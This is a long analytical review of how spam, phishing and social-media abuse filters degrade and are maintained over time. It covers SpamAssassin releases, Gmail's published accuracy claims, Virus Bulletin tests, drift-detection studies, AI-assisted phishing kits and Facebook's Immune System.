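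The rules of the oldest release tested, from 2002, stayed useful longest and declined more slowly than those of later releases. If patches added up to a lasting improvement, the later rules should have lasted longer. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because all 655 rules in the 2002 release counted as new, including any that had already proved useful in earlier versions.

The researchers then compared the releases' full rule sets, counting a release as the best at detecting a message if the message matched more of its rules than of any other release's. Every release after the first did best on spam from the year before it came out. Release 3.2.0, from January 2007, was best for more than 65% of 2006 spam but less than 30% of 2007 spam. Guerra and colleagues infer that the 2006 spam had peculiarities that spammers quickly abandoned once 3.2.0 appeared.

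That inference is open to doubt, because the fall from 65% to 30% is the study's most dramatic result but probably its least secure. The messages came from an archive that Bruce Guenter has collected since 1998 through spam traps. Wang, Irani and Pu (2013), in *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years*, used the same archive and reported Guenter's explanation for a spike in its volume in 2006. One trap had a wildcard address, which accepts mail for many names, and it received more and more spam, mostly duplicates of messages he already had. He disabled it after 2006. If Guerra and colleagues' sample included mail from that trap, part of the fall came from the change in how Guenter collected spam.

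Older kinds of spam persisted alongside newer ones. Of the spam from early 2010, about 60% matched more rules in the 2009 release than in any other, more than 15% matched the most in 3.2.0, and the rest matched the most in still older releases. The share that 3.2.0 detected best was also rising again. Guerra and colleagues suggest that spammers may have gone back to a tactic that the newest release detected poorly, as the simulated spammer of Dalvi and colleagues did.

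### Techniques that died out and techniques that spread

Each rule detects one way of building a spam message, so the researchers could compare how common a technique was before and after SpamAssassin had a rule for it. Most techniques became rarer, but some became several times more common. These are among the largest changes in each direction:

| Technique | First release with the rule | Share of spam before | Share of spam after |
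|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid imitation of a Microsoft Outlook message number | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
| Invalid date | 2002 | 23% | 4% |
| Sender's address ends in digits | 2002 | 19% | 6% |
| Subject line in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer's name contains its numeric address | 2007 | 2% | 9% |
| Sending computer's name suggests a changing (dynamic) address | 2004 | 1% | 7% |

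By 2003, SpamAssassin had rules for all ten of the techniques that declined most. Several were careless mistakes that a spammer could easily correct in his software. Five of the ten that spread most involve the name a sending computer gives when it connects to a mail server. These names are typical of home computers, so the signs presumably spread with botnets regardless of SpamAssassin's rules, because the savings from sending through other people's machines outweighed a few extra points on the spam score.

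Calton Pu and Steve Webb had already divided spam techniques in this way in 2006, in *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques*. They called a technique extinct if it fell to nearly nothing during their study, and co-existing if spammers kept using it although filters detected it. One of their examples was disguising words with HTML, the formatting language of web pages. Its use rose in 2003 and declined slowly from the end of that year, which they attributed to successful filtering. Guerra and colleagues found that SpamAssassin's rules against it first appeared in the June 2004 release, and they regard this as confirming the explanation. But the decline had begun about six months earlier. Other filters may already have been catching the trick, or spammers may have had another reason to drop it.

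### Four groups of messages

Guerra and colleagues recorded which of the six releases scored each message above 5. They then ran a clustering program that groups messages with similar records and determines the number of groups automatically, which produced four groups. The table shows the share of each group that each release identified as spam.

| Group | Share of archive | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 | 2009 |
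|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical spam, such as plain mentions of Viagra | 41% | 57% | 79% | 83% | 88% | 98% | 97% |
| Spam that became common around 2004 | 36% | 7% | 6% | 2% | 22% | 100% | 99% |
| Spam that grew from 2007 | 12% | 18% | 20% | 1% | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Spam that every release handled badly | 11% | 17% | 15% | 2% | 2% | 33% | 0% |

Weighting the groups by size gives the share of the whole archive that each release would have stopped: about 30% for the 2002 release, 39% for 2003, 35% for 2004, 44% for 2005, 80% for 2007 and 87% for 2009. The 2009 release used 180 fewer rules than the 2002 release. The later releases had the advantage of hindsight, because their developers had already seen most of the spam in the archive, so the increase does not by itself show steady improvement.

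A fairer test uses only the spam at the end of the period, when about 20% of spam was classical and almost 50% was the type that became common around 2004. If each release caught the same share of each type of spam every year, the 2002 release would have stopped roughly 20% of this late spam, the 2005 release about 30%, and the 2009 release at least 70%. Most of this gap between frozen and maintained versions had opened within five years.

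The developers were also slow to respond to new kinds of spam. The spam that became common around 2004 got past every release until January 2007, and the type that started growing in 2007 got past them until June 2009. Guerra and colleagues found that a kind of spam usually had to reach about 10% of all spam before the rules caught up with it. Every release handled one group of spam badly. The 2002 release stopped 17% of it, and the newest stopped none. Most of that group dates from before 2002, and the researchers think that earlier filters had nearly eliminated it and the developers no longer considered it worth writing rules for. They saw it increase slightly in recent years.

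Spammers responded to detection more slowly than the decay of the rules suggests. Spam of the 2004 type still made up almost half of the total in 2010, three years after SpamAssassin began to stop nearly all of it. Guerra and colleagues point out that some of the many spammers use old bulk-mail software or still believe in their old methods. These spammers also reach people whose mail passes through a different filter, or none. The researchers therefore propose combining old and new filters.

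### What the archive leaves out

All the messages came from spam traps, so the study included no legitimate mail and could not measure false positives. The later releases may have stopped more spam only because their rules gave higher scores to all mail, including newsletters and receipts.

The researchers also switched off the blacklists and every other test that needed outside information, because nobody had saved the blacklists of earlier years. The developers had set the threshold of 5 assuming that blacklists would add points too, so the catch rates are lower than users would have seen, particularly for botnet mail, which a blacklist might stop regardless of its content. Guerra and colleagues believe that this does not change the overall picture. However, the two-year delays apply to the rules alone, and a user with a trained word filter and up-to-date blacklists may hardly have noticed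 them.

### The claim that spam changes slowly

Some researchers of the time thought that spam did not change quickly. In *Update from the Analysis & Characterization Group*, a message to a mailing list of anti-spam researchers, Sullivan (2003) described an experiment on some 2,500 spam messages spanning two and a half years. He found that spam changed "*very* slowly", and that at its most volatile it had long stable periods with occasional jumps. He presented the work as *The Myth of Spam Volatility* at a spam conference at MIT in January 2004.

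According to Guerra and colleagues, Sullivan ran SpamAssassin on the messages and applied principal component analysis, which condenses many overlapping measurements into a few combined scales. Two scales preserved 86% of the information in the test results. The first preserved 70% and did not change over time, while the second preserved 16% and changed.

The mail seems to have come from one person. In April 2004 a SpamBayes developer warned colleagues against testing on old messages. Juntunen (2004) replied in *spambayes-dev Digest, Vol 12, Issue 15* that he had saved all his spam since late 2000 and that Sullivan had analysed it. He said he had about 12,000 messages, so Sullivan may have used only some of them or extended the work later.

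Sullivan's conclusion is weakened by his use of a single SpamAssassin release. The program detects only techniques it has rules for, so new ones do not appear in his results. Guerra and colleagues partly solved this problem by using several releases, because the rules of 2007 can reveal techniques that the rules of 2003 miss. Sullivan's percentages also measure how much messages differ from one another, not how many a filter would miss. A small change can move a message from 5.2 points to 3.7, which is below SpamAssassin's default spam threshold of 5.

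The dates also explain some of the disagreement. Sullivan's data ended in 2003, just before the type of spam that defeated four releases became common. Guerra and colleagues suspect that spam changed more slowly before 2002, because the 2002 rules worked well on older messages, so Sullivan may have been right about the years he studied.

Pu and Webb's counts suggest much faster change. In *Spam Construction Trends* (2008), Irwin and Friedman report that 236 of the 495 SpamAssassin tests in Pu and Webb's study detected techniques that went extinct, 64 detected techniques that co-existed with the filters, and 195 showed a mixed or erratic pattern. Irwin and Friedman repeated the analysis on 169,274 messages that reached South African mail servers between 2003 and 2007, and classed 316 techniques as extinct, 197 as co-existing and 111 as mixed. About half of the detectable techniques disappeared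 in each study.

The replication cannot support much more than that. Pu and Webb had not published their exact definitions, so Irwin and Friedman wrote their own, which count a technique as extinct even if it never appeared in the mail. They also used a newer version of SpamAssassin, which kept only 383 of the previous version's 795 tests. Neither study's results are enough to support their suggestion that every technique eventually dies out.

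Wang and colleagues followed the Guenter archive for longer, through 5.1 million messages from 1998 to mid-2013. A later version, *Is Email Business Dying?*, covers 5.5 million. They were responding to an article from the security company Kaspersky, which said spam was declining after its share of email fell to a five-year low in 2012. Messages with HTML pages peaked in 2003, 2007 and 2009. The share with links dropped until 2011 and then rose sharply, which the researchers think may be due to shortened and hidden web addresses that filters found hard to check. Until 2004 the most common topic was business news. After that the leading topic kept changing, and by 2013 it was account information, much of it from spammers posing as the support staff of social networks.

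Wang and colleagues conclude that spam was becoming more capricious, but they did not test a filter, so their results don't measure how many messages a frozen one would have missed. The archive may also be a poor guide to some tricks, since fewer than 5% of its messages carried an image in any year, even in 2006 and 2007, when image spam peaked elsewhere.

### Frozen and retrained detectors in 2026

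Researchers still run tests of this kind, now on other forms of abuse. Fernando and Komninos (2026), in *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift*, studied phishing, which tricks people into giving away passwords and other private information, often through a link to a fake website. They took about 10,000 web addresses, some phishing and some harmless, from each of four collections dating from 2016 to 2024. From 75 features, such as the characters in the address and whether it redirects, they trained classifiers on one year and tested them on later ones. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, caught these shares of the phishing addresses:

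| Trained on | Tested on 2016 | Tested on 2019 | Tested on 2021 | Tested on 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 86.3% | 56.2% | 65.9% | 56.9% |
| 2019 | – | 83.1% | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| 2021 | – | – | 78.4% | 68.9% |

Classifiers trained on more recent data did better on every later year. The 2016 classifier blocked 21.4% of legitimate addresses in 2019, up from 10.8% in 2016, so lowering its threshold alone could not have fixed it.

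Three years after training, the 2016 classifier had lost 30 percentage points and the 2021 classifier less than 10. This slower decay is not evidence that patches were adding up, because Fernando and Komninos trained each classifier on a single year and carried nothing over from one to the next. The collections also came from different sources, and the 2016 classifier did better on 2021 than on 2019, so time was not the only difference between the collections.

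Instead of retraining the classifiers, the researchers added a layer that measures how closely an address resembles known phishing and known harmless addresses, and overrules the classifier if its verdict looks wrong. With this layer, the 2016 random forest caught 74% to 75% of phishing in all three later years, a substantial improvement but still about 12 points below its original catch rate. The layer needs a further set of addresses for calibration. The results for the other two types of classifier are less reliable, because some rows of the published tables are identical where they ought to differ.

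Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, retrained their classifiers, which the phishing study had not done. They took 23,190 malicious Android programs from five families, sorted each family by date and divided it into batches of 50, with 30 programs for training and 20 for testing. They tested how well four types of classifier could tell one family from another, using all 20 ordered pairs of families.

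They compared a frozen classifier, trained only on the first batch, with one retrained from scratch on every batch and one retrained from scratch only when a drift detector raised an alarm. Their preferred detector draws a boundary around the typical programs in one batch and measures the proportion of programs in the next batch that fall outside it. If that proportion changes by more than a set amount, the detector reports drift. The detector doesn't need labels, although the retraining does.

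Averaged over the pairs, the best frozen classifier was right 84.2% of the time and the best periodically retrained one 96.7%. Retraining only when a detector triggered it kept most of that gain with less than half the retrainings. With the preferred detector, the same type of classifier that scored 96.7% reached 94.9% with more than 65% fewer retrainings. The two other detectors gave 94.8% with about 58% fewer and 93.8% with about 69% fewer.

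The design makes both the gap and the saving hard to carry over to a working filter:

- The classifiers never saw a harmless program, so the results concern sorting malware into families, not finding it.
- The researchers tuned each classifier's settings on the test programs. They did this knowingly, because the batches were too small to set any aside, and they describe the results as an upper limit on performance.
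- Half the programs in every test were the same 20 from the comparison family. If the frozen classifier got all of those right, its accuracy on the changing family was only about 68%.
- Some programs carry dates from 2005, before any Android phone was on sale, so part of the timeline is wrong.

Even the detector that triggered the fewest retrainings did so in about three of every ten batches. If there were convergence, these alarms should have become rarer towards the end of the fifteen years, but the averages do not show whether they did.

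## Gmail's spam filter, 2004 to 2026

Google launched Gmail in April 2004. Nobody outside the company can test old versions of Gmail's spam filter, but Google publishes claims about how well the filter works and accounts of the larger changes to it. *Spam does not bring us joy* (Kumaran, 2019) put Gmail's users at 1.5 billion a month, so these claims cover far more mail than TREC or Guenter's archive ever held.

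### Google's figures from 2012 to 2020

Early claims about the filter were general. *How our spam filter works* (Jackson, 2007) reported that spam aimed at Gmail was increasing while less of it reached inboxes. Google gave percentages in April 2012 in response to Microsoft's claim that Hotmail had the better filter, according to TechZone360's *Gmail Stats Claim its Anti-spam System is Better than Hotmail's* (2012). Later figures come from Google (2015), two posts by Google (2017), Kumaran, and Google's *Improving Malicious Document Detection in Gmail with Deep Learning* (2020).

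| Date | Claim | What the percentage is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| April 2012 | Spam is under 1% of the average inbox, and false positives are under 1% | Mail in the inbox; not stated for false positives |
| July 2015 | Spam is under 0.1% of the average inbox, and under 0.05% of wanted mail goes to the spam folder | Mail in the inbox; wanted mail |
| 5 May 2017 | 99.9% accuracy in spam detection | Not stated |
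| 31 May 2017 | More than 99% accuracy in spam detection | Not stated |
| February 2019 | More than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware blocked | All abusive mail |
| February 2020 | More than 99.9% of threats blocked | All "threats" |

The inbox figures from 2012 and 2015 measure how much of the mail in inboxes is spam, while the claims from 2019 and 2020 measure how much spam the filter catches. Google's posts do not define accuracy, which normally means the share of all verdicts, on both spam and legitimate mail, that are correct. The two posts from May 2017 appeared 26 days apart, and the accuracy claimed in the second allows for up to ten times as many errors as the accuracy claimed in the first.

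Converting between these measures requires knowing how much incoming mail is spam. Millman, in *Google claims to block 99.9% of phishing attacks using machine learning*, quotes an estimate of 50% to 70% from Andy Wen, a Google product manager. The table shows how many spam messages would reach inboxes per million messages sent to Gmail if each claim were exactly true and all legitimate mail arrived.

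| Claim | If 50% of incoming mail is spam | If 70% is spam |
|---|---|---|
| Spam is 0.1% of the inbox | 500 | 300 |
| The filter blocks 99.9% of spam | 500 | 700 |
| 99.9% of verdicts are right, and every error is a miss | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If half of incoming mail is spam, the 2015 and 2019 claims are equivalent. If 70% is spam, a filter that only just met the 2019 claim would deliver more than twice as much spam as the 2015 claim allowed. Millman's article opens with another version of the claim, that Gmail blocks 99.9% of the phishing attempts it detects. That figure would not count the phishing that Gmail fails to detect.

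"More than 99.9%" is also too coarse to show much change. A filter that catches 99.91% of spam misses nine times as much as one that catches 99.99%, yet Google could describe both as catching "more than 99.9%". The only visible change came between 2012 and 2015, when the limit on spam in the average inbox fell from 1% to 0.1%. Because these are upper limits, the actual share may not have fallen tenfold.

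### What Google counts as an error

Google's *So much time, so little spam*, an undated page promoting the filter, defines false positives as the share of good mail that users report as "Not spam", and it also measures missed spam by user reports. The counts therefore omit spam that nobody reports and legitimate messages that sit unnoticed in the spam folder.

Users can find a false positive only by opening the spam folder. The same page tells them that they should never have to look there, and Jackson wrote that he had stopped checking his. Google (2009) repeated the advice while apologising for a fault that had sent legitimate mail to spam for about two hours one Saturday morning. If most people follow the advice, the reported false-positive rate is too low by an unknown amount. Google may correct for this by having staff check samples of mail, but the page mentions only user reports.

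The reports also determine what counts as spam. Microsoft said in early 2012 that spam made up less than 3% of the average Hotmail inbox, counting only unsolicited mail. Google counted whatever users marked as spam, including newsletters they had signed up for and no longer wanted. In 2015 the filter began to learn individual preferences, so it could deliver a newsletter to one person's inbox and send the same one to another's spam folder. This is probably better for users, but the definition of an error changed along with the filter.

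Lyris, an email marketing firm, subscribed to large numbers of legitimate newsletters and counted how many did not arrive. Virus Bulletin's *Gmail slashes spam FPs* (2006) reported that Gmail blocked 44% of them in one quarter of 2006 and 2.97% in the next. Hotmail's rate fell from 23% to 18.2%. Lyris had an interest in newsletters getting through, and newsletters are among the hardest legitimate messages to tell from spam. Still, Gmail's drop shows that a filter's error rate can change greatly in three months.

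The other measurement, by a company called Cascade, appeared in February 2012. Cascade spread new Hotmail, Gmail and Yahoo addresses around the web to attract spam. Spam made up 48.57% of the mail in the Hotmail inboxes, 48.88% in Gmail's and 58.33% in Yahoo's, according to Neowin's *microsoft hotmail has better spam protection than gmail*. The Next Web's *Hotmail's war on spam produces head-turning results* (2012) notes that Microsoft paid for the study. Two months later, Google said the average Gmail inbox was less than 1% spam.

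Both figures could be right, because the test accounts had no normal correspondence. Ten missed spam messages make up half of an inbox that holds ten legitimate ones, but only 1% of an inbox that holds 990. Virus Bulletin's *'Hotmail and Gmail have best spam filter' says Cascade spam test* (2012) calls it regrettable that the testers ignored false positives, and says that measuring the spam share of an inbox is possibly a more serious flaw. Google's figures for 2012 and 2015 have the same flaw, since they improve whenever people receive more wanted mail.

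Nearly two thirds of the mail in the test's unfiltered account was spam. If all the accounts received similar mail and Gmail blocked nothing legitimate, that would mean its filter stopped only about half of the spam.

### Changes to the filter since 2015

Users have supplied labels for Gmail's filter from early on by clicking "Report spam" and "Not spam". According to an undated page, Gmail often blocked a new type of junk mail within minutes of a spammer sending it. Gmail used software from Google's book-scanning project to read the text in image spam.

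In 2015 Google added an artificial neural network, a classifier that learns its own combinations of features, to catch spam that could pass for wanted mail. In 2017 it began delaying some suspicious messages, fewer than 0.05% of the total, for a slower phishing check.

In a 2019 post, Kumaran announced models built with TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software. They caught spam made of images, emails with hidden content, and mail from newly created domains that mixed a little spam into legitimate traffic. Google said the models blocked about 100 million more spam messages a day, which Kumaran said were among the less than 0.1% of spam that Gmail had missed.

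For that to be literally true, spammers would have to send Gmail at least 100 billion messages a day, or about 67 for every monthly user. If they sent fewer, the old filter had been blocking less than 99.9% of spam by the new filter's standard. Perhaps users had not reported much of this spam, so Google had not counted it as missed.

A year later Google reported that Gmail's malware scanner processed more than 300 billion attachments a week, and that 63% of the malicious documents it blocked differed from day to day. A list of one day's malicious documents would therefore match only about 37% of the next day's.

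Two files can differ in a few characters and do the same thing, so the figure does not mean that a classifier would lose 63% of its catch rate overnight. Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* (2026) reports that Cofense, which sells protection against phishing, found a similar split in 2025. Of the web addresses that attackers used to start infections, 76% appeared only once among Cofense's customers, but 94% relied on infrastructure the company had seen before. Every day, attackers replace the parts that are easy to change, but they keep the servers behind them much longer. This may be why the phishing classifier that Fernando and Komninos trained on 2016 data took three years to lose 30 percentage points.

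At the end of 2019 Google launched a deep-learning scanner for Office documents, which ran alongside the existing scanners. It detected 10% more of the documents that contained malicious scripts. Google said it improved the detection rate by 150% against attacks that came in sudden bursts. An increase of 150% multiplies a rate by two and a half, so the old scanners were catching at most 40% of these attacks at a time when Google claimed to block more than 99.9% of threats. Other parts of Gmail, such as checks on the sender, may have stopped many of them, but a high overall rate is compatible with missing most attacks of one kind.

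The next large change concerned disguised text. By 2023 spammers were using more than simple substitutions such as "V1agra". The Unicode character standard includes many symbols that look like ordinary letters, such as a mathematical bold C, so a reader could see "Check Your Account" while the filter received a row of mathematical symbols. Amadeo (2023), in *Gmail's AI-powered spam detection is its biggest security upgrade in years*, wrote that such emails regularly reached his Gmail inbox in the first half of that year.

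Graham's word-counting filter could learn a new misspelling from about five examples, but a spammer with thousands of lookalike characters can spell a word differently in every message. Google responded with RETVec, a program that turns text into numbers for a classifier. Google trained it so that typos, inserted characters and lookalike letters would make little difference to the result. It needs no list of known words and works in over 100 languages. Amadeo said the disguised emails had stopped being a problem for him in the months before Google announced RETVec.

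Google reported that replacing the old text component with RETVec improved the spam detection rate by 38% and cut false positives by 19.4%. The 38% cannot refer to the whole filter, which already caught more than about 72% of spam, because a 38% increase from there would exceed 100%. The figure presumably describes one of several classifiers, or a difficult subset of spam.

RETVec is the strongest example in Gmail's history of a patch that blocks a whole class of evasion tricks, but it does nothing about spam in plain, correctly spelled English.

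Google thus made a substantial change to the filter every few years between 2015 and 2023. If the filter had reached an error floor, this work should have dwindled, so the record better fits a filter that was keeping pace with evasion. The evidence is weak because Google has not published how quickly the filter would have deteriorated without each change. Some of the work has also become more efficient. RETVec cut the model's use of Google's specialised chips by 83%, and Kumaran said that TensorFlow let fewer engineers run more experiments.

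### Virus Bulletin's tests of other filters

Virus Bulletin, a British organisation that certifies security products, published no results for Gmail in its 2010 or 2026 tests, but the tests show what other commercial filters can achieve. Virus Bulletin sends the same live stream of spam and legitimate mail to every product at once. Vendors keep their products up to date as they would for customers, so the results are for maintained classifiers.

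*VBSpam comparative review* (Grooten, 2010) tested 14 full products over Christmas 2009 on 246,758 spam messages and 2,811 legitimate ones. The products caught between 95.94% and 99.65% of the spam, and all of them blocked some legitimate mail. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) ran the test for 16 days in May 2026 on 97,781 spam messages and 1,177 legitimate ones. Seven of the ten full products caught more than 99.9% of the spam and blocked no legitimate mail.

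Bitdefender and FortiMail took part both times. Grooten warned that a 98% catch rate in one test does not mean the same as 98% in another. The fairest comparison uses only the spam from Project Honey Pot, a network of spam traps that supplied most of the messages in both years.

| | Bitdefender 2009–10 | Bitdefender 2026 | FortiMail 2009–10 | FortiMail 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All spam caught | 98.14% | 99.982% | 98.40% | 99.950% |
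| Project Honey Pot spam caught | 98.86% | 99.991% | 98.79% | 99.945% |
| Legitimate mail blocked | 0.605% | 0% | 0.427% | 0% |

On the Project Honey Pot spam, Bitdefender's miss rate fell from 1.14% to 0.009%, and FortiMail's fell from 1.21% to 0.055%. False positives fell too, so the vendors did not achieve this by lowering their spam thresholds. Virus Bulletin has also made its award harder to win. In 2010, a product passed if its catch rate minus three times its false-positive rate was at least 96. In 2026, the multiplier was five and the pass mark was 98.

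Progress was uneven. Virus Bulletin (2012) reported in November that catch rates had improved after declining earlier in the year, though the filters still lagged on phishing. One Kaspersky product's score rose from 99.39% in March 2013 to 99.92% in November, according to Virus Bulletin's *Kaspersky Linux Mail Security VBSpam Test Results Summary* (2015). Grooten (2015) reported in *VBSpam comparative review September 2015* that all the full products had passed for the first time since July 2014. Răileanu and Luca (2021) found in *VBSpam Email Security Comparative Review* that the difficulties came from phishing in languages other than English and from malware campaigns too short for vendors to react to. Răileanu and Luca (2025) concluded in *VBSpam email security comparative review* that the products "manage to keep up".

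These are the best long-run results for maintained spam filters, and they are a real decline in error, which is more than keeping pace requires. Several things make the decline look larger than it may be:

- Vendors choose whether to take part, and half of the products in 2026 did so privately, with no published results. Weak filters may be missing from the tables.
- With 1,177 legitimate messages, a filter that blocks none could still have a true false-positive rate of about 0.25%, five times what Google claimed for Gmail in 2015.
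- Spam traps attract bulk mail. An attacker who writes to one company's accountant will not write to a trap.
- Nobody tested the 2010 versions on the spam of 2026, so the improvement may come from the filters, from easier spam, or from both.

One product, the free open-source filter Rspamd, did badly in May 2026, catching 68.0% of the spam and blocking 39 of the 1,177 legitimate messages. The paid version, Rspamd Premium, caught 93.0% and blocked two. Răileanu and Luca do not explain the difference. If the two versions share the same underlying program, as their names suggest, then the 25-point gap in spam caught comes from whatever the paid version adds, probably fresher rules and data. Well-known methods are evidently not enough for a modern filter to reach 99.9%.

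### Spam that hides behind real services

The emails that Răileanu and Luca picked out as hardest in 2026 looked mostly legitimate. In one, the attacker opened a support ticket in Jira, a widely used business program, containing a false warning that the recipient's Danish web domain was about to be suspended. Jira's servers sent the warning as an ordinary notification, so it passed the checks on its sender. Another message came from a business account that someone had probably hijacked. It had a Word document attached with a purchase order, and the document's only harmful content was a link to an outside page.

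Google had faced the same tactic in 2017. Its 5 May post claiming 99.9% accuracy mainly explained a phishing campaign that had just got through. Users received what looked like a contact's invitation to view a Google document, but the link led to an application that asked for access to their account. If they agreed, it sent the same invitation to everyone in their address book. Google stopped the campaign within an hour and said it had affected fewer than 0.1% of users, which could still mean up to a million people per billion users.

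An error floor would probably appear in cases like these, because the sender, wording and format can all be genuine. The filter has to follow the link, sometimes after opening an attachment, and attackers can add further steps. Operators can still find new features this way, but collecting each one takes more work than counting words did.

Hijacked accounts are also hard to count. When Google said that it had reduced the number of hijacked Gmail accounts, Virus Bulletin's *VB data supports Google's claim to having reduced compromised accounts* (2013) pointed out that attackers would ideally hijack accounts without anyone noticing, and that such accounts would not appear in Google's statistic. Virus Bulletin therefore looked at the spam from hijacked accounts in its own streams of legitimate mail. It found a little from Gmail and far more from Yahoo, which partly supports Google's claim. This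 is a rare check on a Google figure using data from outside the company.

### The growing volume of bad advertisements

Google also publishes yearly counts of ads that break its rules, a problem related to spam. It blocked or removed 5.1 billion ads in 2024 and more than 8.3 billion in 2025, of which 602 million broke the rules most closely associated with scams, according to an Associated Press story on the radio station WTOP's site about Google's April 2026 report. Google also suspended about 24.9 million advertiser accounts.

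Google said that its systems, which use its Gemini language models, caught over 99% of violating ads before anybody saw them. If they had caught exactly 99% in both years, the number of violating ads that ran before removal would have risen from about 51 million to about 83 million. The 99% also has the same weakness as the Gmail figures, because Google can count only the violating ads it eventually finds.

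The rise of more than 60% in blocked ads is an imprecise measure of abuse, because better detection, stricter rules and scammers who submit ten versions of an ad after Google rejects the first all raise the count. Google reported that it wrongly suspended 80% fewer advertisers than the year before, so it probably did not block more ads just by being less careful. It still employs thousands of people to write and enforce its advertising policies.

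### Machine-written phishing

Spammers have had access to the same language models as everyone else since 2022, but it is uncertain how much spam they write with them. The most quoted figures come from companies that sell email security and benefit if the threat looks new and large. Kaseya, a security company, cites industry research that 83% of phishing emails use AI content in some way (ITPro, *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year*). StrongestLayer (2026), another vendor, examined 2,042 attacks that had got past other companies' filters and found signs of AI in about 45%.

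If AI helped phishing emails get past filters, AI use should be more common in the emails that got through than in phishing in general. These figures show the opposite, so the two companies are probably measuring different things. "AI content in some way" could include a translated sentence or a generated logo. No one can reliably tell from the text alone whether a person or a program wrote a short business email. StrongestLayer's forecast that the share will reach 75% to 95% within 18 months deserves even less weight than its count.

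The variety of phishing messages is easier to verify than their authorship. Huntress, also a security vendor, found no two identical phishing messages across hundreds of incidents in early 2026, according to Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026). StrongestLayer reported that variants of an AI-written attack were only 12% to 18% similar to one another. If these findings are right, filters that recognise copies of a known message have lost most of their value, whoever wrote the messages. Filters that judge the sender, the link or the request lose less. Cofense's finding that most attacks reuse old infrastructure supports this, although Cofense also has a product to sell.

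A kit called TheMailer, which researchers at the security company Varonis found, automates the attacker's side of the patching loop. It tests scam emails against spam filters and rewrites the blocked ones until they get through (Udinmwen, 2026, *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams*). The buyer connects it to a commercial language model such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The kit sorts recipients by email provider and adapts its messages to each provider's filter. It also has an option to remove the stylistic signs of machine writing, which would make estimates like StrongestLayer's too low. ilsoftware.it's *Allarme TheMailer* reports that the kit appeared on a criminal forum in March 2026, that the post drew more than 24,000 views, and that licences cost up to $6,000.

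Spammers have always been able to test a filter by sending messages to their own accounts until one arrived. Dalvi and colleagues simulated a spammer who was penalized for every change to a message and could only add words or swap them for synonyms. With a language model, a spammer can rewrite the whole text with little effort and keep the sales pitch.

Forum views and a price list show that criminals were interested in the kit, but not how many bought it or how often the rewritten emails get through. For a provider, the kit would mainly change how often new tricks appear. If automatic testing finds one every six days instead of every month, a provider that takes three days to respond is exposed half the time instead of a tenth. To get back to a tenth, it would have to respond within about 14 hours.

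## Spam, fake accounts and hate speech on social media

A slow response to an attack does more harm on a social network than in email. Someone who hijacks a Facebook account can message hundreds of the owner's friends, who tend to trust messages from a friend, and each one who is fooled gives the attacker another account to send from. *Facebook Immune System*, a 2011 paper by the Facebook engineers Stein, Chen and Mangla, explains the company's defences and divides the contest between attacker and defender into four phases that can repeat indefinitely.

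### The four phases of an attack

| Phase | What happens | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Abuse spreads and Facebook has not noticed it | Attacker |
| Detect | Facebook has noticed, but is still training a model or listing the harmful links | Attacker |
| Defence | Facebook's response works and the attacker has not noticed | Defender |
| Mutate | The attacker has noticed and is looking for a way round | Defender |

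The attacker keeps the advantage during the detect phase, because abuse gets through until the response is ready. Suppose one round lasts 24 hours, with six hours of attack, two of detection, twelve of defence and four of mutation. Abuse then reaches people for eight of the 24 hours, or a third of the time. Halving the attack and detection phases would cut this to four hours in 20, or a fifth of the time. Doubling the defence and mutation phases would have the same effect, with abuse getting through for eight hours in 40. Facebook therefore tries to shorten the first two phases and lengthen the last two, so that attackers do more work for less return.

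User reports and software that looks for unusual activity shorten the attack phase. Tools for building classifiers quickly shorten the detect phase. In Facebook's early system, every new feature needed new code on thousands of machines, so the engineers wrote a small programming language that let them define a feature and load it into running classifiers. Facebook lengthens the defence phase by hiding its response. Messages sent from a suspected phishing account are visible only from that account, so an attacker who checks there finds nothing wrong.

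Stein and colleagues would give up some accuracy for speed. In their example, a classifier with a 2% false-positive rate that is ready today, while an attack affects 1,000 users, is better than one with a 1% rate that is ready tomorrow, when the attack affects 100,000.

The mutate phase lasts longer when the features a filter relies on are hard for the attacker to change. Machine-learning engineers ordinarily pick the features that best separate abuse from normal activity, but a feature soon loses its value if the attacker can easily change it. Stein (2011) said in the talk *Protecting the Graph*, "Domains & URLs are cheap. Text is cheaper!" The network address a message comes from is harder to change.

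In one phishing campaign on Facebook, the phishers first sent messages with predictable subject lines from hijacked accounts, and Facebook filtered them by their text. The phishers then added punctuation, formatting codes and images. Facebook responded with features based on spam reports, network addresses and the signs of disguise. To get round the address features, attackers had to use botnets and proxies, which are computers that relay traffic and hide its source. Facebook defeated this campaign, but Stein and colleagues add that similar attacks happened all the time.

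Features that were hard to fake also became less useful over time. Facebook's early classifiers for hijacked accounts relied heavily on the IP address of each login and its distance from the previous one, so attackers logged in through botnets and proxies. Koobface, malware active from 2008 to 2011, ran on the victim's own computer, so the address was genuine. When Facebook demanded that the user solve a puzzle meant to stop automated programs, Koobface showed it to the victim and warned that the computer would shut down unless they solved it. Victims solved these puzzles about as often as ordinary users solved theirs. The most effective defence left was to count how many of the victim's friends marked the messages as spam. Because attackers can file false reports, Facebook limited how many reports each person could make and gave more weight to reliable reporters.

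By March 2011 Facebook's system was checking 25 billion actions a day, with a peak of 650,000 a second. When a user was waiting for the result, it had to answer within 50 milliseconds. Facebook said spam had dropped to less than 4% of messages and affected less than 0.5% of users, according to The Next Web, which cited an article in New Scientist. These figures do not show how much the system achieved, because they lack a starting level and a definition of "affected".

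Facebook's analysts could measure it better by withholding any rule's response from a small group of users and comparing them with everyone else. For example, they could check whether people really rejected the friend requests that a classifier had labeled unwanted. The paper reports no results from these comparisons.

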